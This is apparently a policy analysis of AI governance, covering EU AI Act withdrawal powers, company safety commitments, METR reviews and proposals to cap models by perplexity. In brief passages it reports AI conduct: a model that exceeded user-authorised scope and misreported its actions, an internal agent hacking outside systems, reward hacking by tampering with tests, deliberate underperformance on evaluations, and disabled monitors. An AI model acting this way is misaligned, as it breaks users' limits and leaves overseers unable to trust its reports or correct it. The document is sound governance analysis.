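The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly a risk that arises from the most capable models and could seriously affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Because training compute is only a rough indicator of danger, the Act lets a company argue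 that its model does not present systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold, and it lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold.

The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months. This process is slow compared with the pace of AI development but much faster than passing a new law. Unlike officials under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it.

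The 10^25 threshold is a measured trigger for duties that apply continuously, not for withdrawal. Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Article 55 then requires it to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

Removing a model from the market depends on judgments at several steps:

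1. **An alert.** Under Article 90 a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission can also begin without an alert.
2. **Information and testing.** Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents. Under Article 92 its AI Office can evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code.
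3. **Measures.** Under Article 93 the Commission can require the company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
4. **A hearing.** Article 94 gives the company the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules. It normally has at least 10 working days to respond before a decision, but the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards if the matter is urgent.

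The Act uses the word "request" for these measures, but Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company that does not comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This may be too little to make a company withdraw a very successful model. A company that earned 10% of its turnover from one model in Europe would lose more by withdrawing it for a year than by paying a single maximum fine.

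The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer an alert, finish an evaluation or make a decision. If an evaluation took two weeks, as some of METR's do, and the company then had its 10 working days, a month would pass even with no other delays. The urgent route could be much faster. Read literally, Article 93 requires only that a restriction or withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", not that an evaluation come first. But without an evaluation, the Commission would have less evidence to defend its decision in the EU's courts, so cautious officials would probably want one.

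The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to delay separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. The proposal left the 10^25 presumption, the panel's alerts and the withdrawal power unchanged. The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model so far.

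### Reporting deadlines in the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not give a number of days for general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
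|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Until an incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after that. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

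Most of these reporting deadlines are much shorter than the 15 days in H.R. 9917. In the Medicare case, a five-day deadline would have expired by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. It is debatable whether the code covered that breach, because an internal agent had broken into a system outside Europe. Even if it did, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, not to Australia.

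### Switching off a building or removing a product

A minister with the proposed British power could act within hours, because the operator would have practised the shutdown. The European procedure would almost certainly have been too slow for the Hugging Face breach. Withdrawal also might not have applied to the research model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had never put it on the market.

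The European procedure suits a dispute like the one over Fable 5 in June much better than the British clause does. Under Article 93, the Commission could have discussed the jailbreak with Anthropic and made the company's commitment to its new filter legally binding, while customers kept their access. The British clause has no equivalent procedure, and it would not have applied until the model had contributed to a security compromise.

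Neither power would let a government control the model everywhere. An attacker outside the EU could still use the model after a European withdrawal, and a provider could run it from another country after a British shutdown. Neither would affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The British government's main objection to a kill switch therefore applies to the European power as well. A withdrawal would still protect European businesses that had built the model into their own systems, and losing access to the European market would give the developer a strong reason to fix the model.

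The two powers would be more useful together. Officials could use the European procedure for a danger that develops over weeks, and an emergency power for an attack already under way. The emergency power would need a short time limit, a duty to consider other customers, and court review of the original order. Even then, a British minister would have to be willing to interrupt services that voters rely on, and the Commission to remove a product that European companies had paid for, before either could be sure how bad the danger was.

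## Company if-then commitments and what became of them

AI companies began writing their own if-then commitments in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar ones. A company can commit itself much faster than a legislature can, and it knows more about its models than any official does. But it can rewrite the commitment whenever its leadership agrees.

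### Capability, safeguard and delay

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. In the example from his Carnegie Endowment primer, a developer whose model could act as a weapons adviser could release it only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to extract that advice. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. It would promise not to release the model, or even keep it, until it could do both. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the capability is near.

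Without the promise to delay, a company whose safeguards were late could carry on. All three companies' early policies provided for a delay, but on different terms.

| Company | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model still rates "high" in any of four risk categories after safeguards | No release |
| OpenAI | A model still rates "critical" after safeguards | No further development |
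| Anthropic | A model substantially increases the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm | Stronger security and protection against misuse, with a pause if they are not ready |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a test threshold before safeguards are ready | A hold on release or development, or "additional protocols" such as more precise tests |

Google DeepMind kept the most discretion. It did not specify which safeguards each capability required, and it could respond to a crossed threshold with more testing.

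In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including these three, made such promises to governments by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish, before the February 2025 summit in France, the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and the commitments contained no penalty for companies that broke them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts 12 companies with frameworks of this kind, including Anthropic. If that count is complete, at least four of the sixteen did not keep their promise.

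### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The ASL-3 rules on releasing a model were mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest skills and resources from using it to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

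Anthropic (2026) later called this problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to show that it was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial finishes.

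The commitment took effect despite this uncertainty because of its wording. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Nobody could make that case for Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards. If the rule had required proof of the capability, Anthropic could have released the model with weaker safeguards and waited for better evidence. Legislators could put the burden of proof on developers in the same way.

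Anthropic kept this promise but narrowed it first. Eight days before the activation, it revised the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. The change may have been reasonable, since such employees are very hard to stop, but its timing suggests that a company may be tempted to redefine a safeguard it can't finish in time.

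Anthropic activated the safeguards when its policy required, but they later proved incomplete. They rely heavily on classifiers, separate programs that check prompts and answers for dangerous content. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company raised its assessment of the chemical and biological risk for that period.

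### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy went beyond ASL-3. It said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up, according to a passage quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others did.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people make known chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal a model, but it says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

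An appendix retains a promise to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
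2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. It will then delay until it matches their precautions.

**The most likely situation falls between these two.** Several companies are roughly level, and at least one is careless or keeps its safety practices secret. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. Even the two listed situations require clear or strong evidence about rivals' unreleased work, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often know too little to tell whether they apply.

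Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, so crossing one would not persuade governments or rivals to act. Second, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety. Third, the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

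Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Rewriting the policy openly was more honest than keeping its wording while weakening what it required. But Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had ever forced the company to stop. The company says the situation it feared, in which it would stop while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

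Karnofsky, whose primer had made the case for if-then commitments, supported the rewrite. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now regards the strategy of specific commitments as a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Version 3.0 introduced a roadmap of public goals, including ambitious security research and better monitoring of AI development inside the company. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and says explicitly that they are not hard commitments. Version 3.0 also introduced a requirement to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months.

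The thresholds have kept changing since then. Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July. The contents page of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Some updating is necessary when a test stops being informative, but an outsider who wants to know whether a model crossed a threshold must first find out which version applied at the time.

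### OpenAI's exception for rivals and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had added an exception to its commitments almost a year before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contained its risk levels, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

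OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. The exception changed its promise in advance, since the earlier limits depended only on how OpenAI's own models scored. It is narrower than Anthropic's revision because it applies only after a specific event and requires public disclosure. But if every company adopted such a clause, one careless release could lower everyone's requirements, because each company would only need somewhat stronger safeguards than the weakest one.

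In 2026 OpenAI voluntarily held back, though no rival had done so. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach, it said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

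Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope its users had authorised and at reporting truthfully what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Kanchwala adds that OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex.

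OpenAI did what an if-then commitment would have required, but it is hard to tell which commitment it was keeping. The levels in its original framework measured how dangerous a model's capabilities were, while Jain's reasons concerned how the model behaved. The company therefore seems to have relied on its own judgment, informed by tests, and outsiders could not have predicted from a published threshold that the model would fail.

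Comparing a model with its predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor is unsafe. GPT-6 Astra stayed in use and was the model behind one of the disabled monitors in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously but objects to a private company making the decision. The same executives could have looked at the same test results and released the model, and it is not clear that any American official could have stopped them, except perhaps by improvising with export controls again.

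### Would stopping alone make anyone safer?

Both companies make versions of the argument that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, so a company that stops alone removes only its own share. Anthropic expects that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development, and that the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

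Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this strategy in October in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei argues that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is among the leaders. He lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's SB 53, its strict filters on biology and its delay of Mythos.

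The strength of the argument depends on how close the careless rivals are. If the nearest one is a year behind, a company can pause for six months and still be ahead when it resumes. Anthropic accepts this in the first situation in its appendix. When several companies are level, a lone pause buys less time, though it might still help by convincing a government that the danger is real. Anthropic had hoped for such an effect when it first set its thresholds and says it saw little of it, but it never tested the effect of a pause.

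Any company in the race can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop, even if each would prefer that everyone did. This supports rules that bind every developer. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether they have done so. OpenAI's leaders have since called for the laboratories to agree on shared limits.

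Critics reply that a promise does not constrain a company that can rewrite it before having to keep it. Calvin lists the 2026 policy among Anthropic's failings because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. A promise to pause is only useful when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to change the promise. The 2024 Transformer article predicted that companies under competitive pressure would ignore their promises unless someone enforced them, and cited reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing.

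The record since then is somewhat better than that prediction. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were needed, and OpenAI gave up releasing an important model. But both steps were manageable for the companies. Anthropic says that ASL-3 placed a reasonable burden on its operations, and OpenAI released a newer model within about two months. Anthropic withdrew the commitment that could have stopped its work indefinitely.

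Amodei defends the revision as necessary for flexibility. He has a point about the safeguards, since a list of controls written in 2023 would fit the models of 2026 badly. But a company can revise its list of safeguards and still promise to stop when it has none that work. Anthropic could have kept that promise and required a waiting period, or the consent of an outside body, before weakening it. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance structure. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give anyone time to contest a change beforehand.

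Laws based on these policies only partly solve the problem. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all call for leading developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic meets such requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin calls it weaker than the main policy and says it contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If a legislature requires a framework but leaves its content to the developer, the developer will probably write one it is confident it can satisfy.

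### What METR could check

So far the companies have decided for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a *Risk Report* only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. Anthropic has also invited METR to review its reports when the policy did not require it.

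In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. That kind of evidence is available only after people have used a model for some time, so a company cannot rely on it when deciding whether to release one.

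METR's October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

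Their best guess was that Anthropic was correct to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. A low rating based on limited abilities stops being valid as models improve, and if the methods cannot detect the increase in risk, the company could pass its threshold without noticing.

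In a third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed a different threshold, the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

In February, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It later revised the threshold, but its August report still discussed a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than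 too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The speed-up measurement is too uncertain to settle whether 1.97 is really below the threshold of 2. In its wider assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR also measured the speed-up against 2024 and 2025, whereas the February threshold referred to 2018 to 2024. An official applying the threshold would have had to choose a baseline and a set of assumptions, and could have reached either answer depending on those choices.

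METR had unusually good access for this assessment. Between 12 August and 29 October it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and it interviewed researchers. It did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other laboratories go faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern and arguably a safety concern too, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

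Outside review can also expose failures, because a company that expects scrutiny has a reason to report them first. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. But the reviews arrive late. METR published its finding about the early warning threshold 113 days after the date of the models it concerned, slightly longer than METR's time horizon takes to double.

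Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. The staff may be able to tell the public sooner that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic will still decide where the threshold is and what to do when a model crosses it. Under version 3.0, it planned to respond to automated research with more security work, fuller monitoring and outside review, but made no general promise to pause.

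## The proposal to cap AI by a measured score

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own thresholds, and both argue that a company that holds back alone mostly gives up its lead. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 22 November he asked rivals to agree on limits tied to *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

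Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises OpenAI's two principles. Laboratories should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and can loosen them as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A laboratory must show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing a limit. OpenAI says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

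Altman and Brockman used to be more doubtful about stopping. In an earlier post, *Governance of superintelligence*, they and Sutskever wrote that preventing superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. The new post names no one to check compliance, and it gives no figure for the first limit and no consequence for crossing it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the post as written. But a laboratory can at least calculate perplexity while it is still training a model, much earlier than most evidence of danger appears.

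### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures only the first of the two main stages of training a large language model. In that stage, *pretraining*, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In the second, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

For each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

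perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after seeing the tokens before it. The expression inside the outer brackets is the *log-perplexity*, which researchers also call the loss. Lower numbers are better.

Suppose the test text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. These multiply to 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01 to the power of −1/4, or 3.16, and the log-perplexity is 1.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for a perplexity of 1.78 and a log-perplexity of 0.58.

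In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. OpenAI tests its models on internal code kept out of the training data, because a model that had memorised the test text would score misleadingly well. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the mathematical model. Small differences in this score can therefore accompany very large differences in ability.

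Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. Laboratories that want a limit in that range therefore have little time to negotiate one.

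The acceleration may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that newer models might do better on the test simply because developers now train them on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that his results for open-weight models changed little whether he used code, web pages or other text. This weakens Ord's objection but does not settle it for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also admits that its set of held-out text is small.

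### What a laboratory would have to prove

Suppose the laboratories set the first limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70. Before a training run, each laboratory would forecast the final score from smaller experiments. It would then measure the score during the run and stop before the score reached 0.70, unless its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. After reaching the milestone, it could continue to the next limit, which would have its own milestone.

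A measurement triggers the limit, but somebody has to judge whether a laboratory has reached the milestone. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wants better tools for watching models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He also wants laboratories to agree on tests for models and check each other's safety claims. A milestone could require, for example, that a monitor catch 99% of the violations that testers plant. But violations that testers think of may be easier to catch than those a more capable model would devise.

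People who set a limit at a particular score also assume that they know roughly which dangers appear there. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. If that continues, laboratories will have to set each limit well before the score at which they expect trouble. They would then sometimes stop when there was no danger, but if they waited for certainty, they would learn which score was dangerous only after passing it.

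### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

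**A limit on loss misses gains from reinforcement learning.** Kaplan compared loss with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

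Mowshowitz sees the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap would still allow. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, he fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall.

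On these figures, a cap on perplexity would slow progress to about 52% of its former speed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models. The estimate may also overstate the cap's effect, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would spend more on everything else. Still, halving the speed of progress would greatly help a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

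**The score is easy to game.** Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. A company could also do this less obviously by reducing every probability its model gives to the correct token by a tenth and spreading the difference over nonsense tokens. This would raise the log-perplexity by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a model's score would go from 0.70 to about 0.805. The company could reverse the change right after the inspection.

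An inspector with full access would probably discover something that crude. If the test text was code, it would be harder to object to a company that trained its model on less code and then restored the model's programming skill through reinforcement learning. Each laboratory also tests on its own code, so a score of 0.80 at OpenAI is not comparable to 0.80 at Anthropic. An outside body could fix this by keeping a secret text, testing every model on it and scoring per character, because models divide text into tokens differently. Laboratories would then have to trust that body with access to their unreleased models.

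**It could push developers toward more dangerous methods.** If laboratories capped only pretraining, they would have a strong reason to do more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for results can learn to get the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the test that scores its code. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents, an admission that is more credible because it reflects badly on the company.

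How serious this is depends on how much capability reinforcement learning can still add. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that it scales surprisingly badly, and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning. If he is right, developers could not easily replace lost pretraining with more reinforcement learning. They could still let models think for longer, which costs more per answer but does not affect the perplexity score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

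Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange might suggest, since Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three are more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, but they are harder to measure. METR had months of access to Anthropic but could not establish whether the company's research had already doubled in speed.

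### Compute, cost, tests and company size

Lawmakers have mostly chosen other measures. Each has different weaknesses, and a law can combine them.

| Measure | What it measures | How early the number is available | How a company could avoid it | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Skill at predicting text | During pretraining, with a forecast beforehand | Worsen the score on purpose, or improve the model later | Within a few years, as later training improves |
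| Training compute | Number of computing operations | Before training | Use more efficient methods, or learn from another model's answers | Quickly, as methods improve |
| Training cost | Money spent on training | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Use low internal prices, or leave out failed runs | Quickly, as computing gets cheaper |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Performance on tasks that resemble a particular harm | Late in training or afterwards | Test with little effort, or train the model to do badly | Quickly, once most models pass |
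| Company size | Revenue, staff or customers | At any time | Develop the model in a small or separate company | Slowly, but it says little about any model |

**Training compute** is an attractive measure because a developer has to plan it. For a standard model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the tokens in the training data. A one-trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. Many developers now use designs that activate only some of the parameters for each token. If the same model activated a tenth of them, it would need about 9 × 10^24 operations and also fall below the European threshold of 10^25.

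In December, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 operations in a training run, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning, which might put some of them above that threshold. But if most stayed below it, the Secretary of Commerce could not use the bill's emergency power against some of the most capable models in the world.

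The same disclosure supports OpenAI's case for perplexity. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity reflects efficiency gains in pretraining that a compute threshold doesn't reflect. Neither measure captures the extra computation a model uses when answering questions. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would keep driving progress, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

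**Training cost** has most of the faults of compute and some of its own. The $100 million test in the AI Kill Switch Act values computing at the market rate, so a company that owns its data centres can't set its own price. The company could still argue about which abandoned runs and experiments count towards the final model. Cost is a reasonable way to spare universities and small firms from paperwork, since few of them could spend $100 million on training.

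**Company size** also works best for deciding who must report to the government and pay for audits. It is a poor trigger for an emergency order, because a large firm may sell only harmless models and a new company with no revenue may train a dangerous one. Size measures are hard to manipulate quickly, though, and officials can check them against audited accounts.

**Dangerous-capability tests** come closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test that simulates a biological attack and, like Karnofsky's trial, compares novices who have a model's help with novices who don't. Testers can run quicker versions on a partly trained model, but later reinforcement learning may change the result.

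The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made separate forecasts for agents with basic tools and prompts and for agents with optimised ones. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could do less optimising. A law that relies on such tests therefore has to specify the effort, for example by giving an outside team the same tools as the developer's best engineers and a minimum number of days. A capable model might also recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

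Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this in MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%. A law with a threshold of 85% would have been triggered by 2023 and could not have distinguished between later models.

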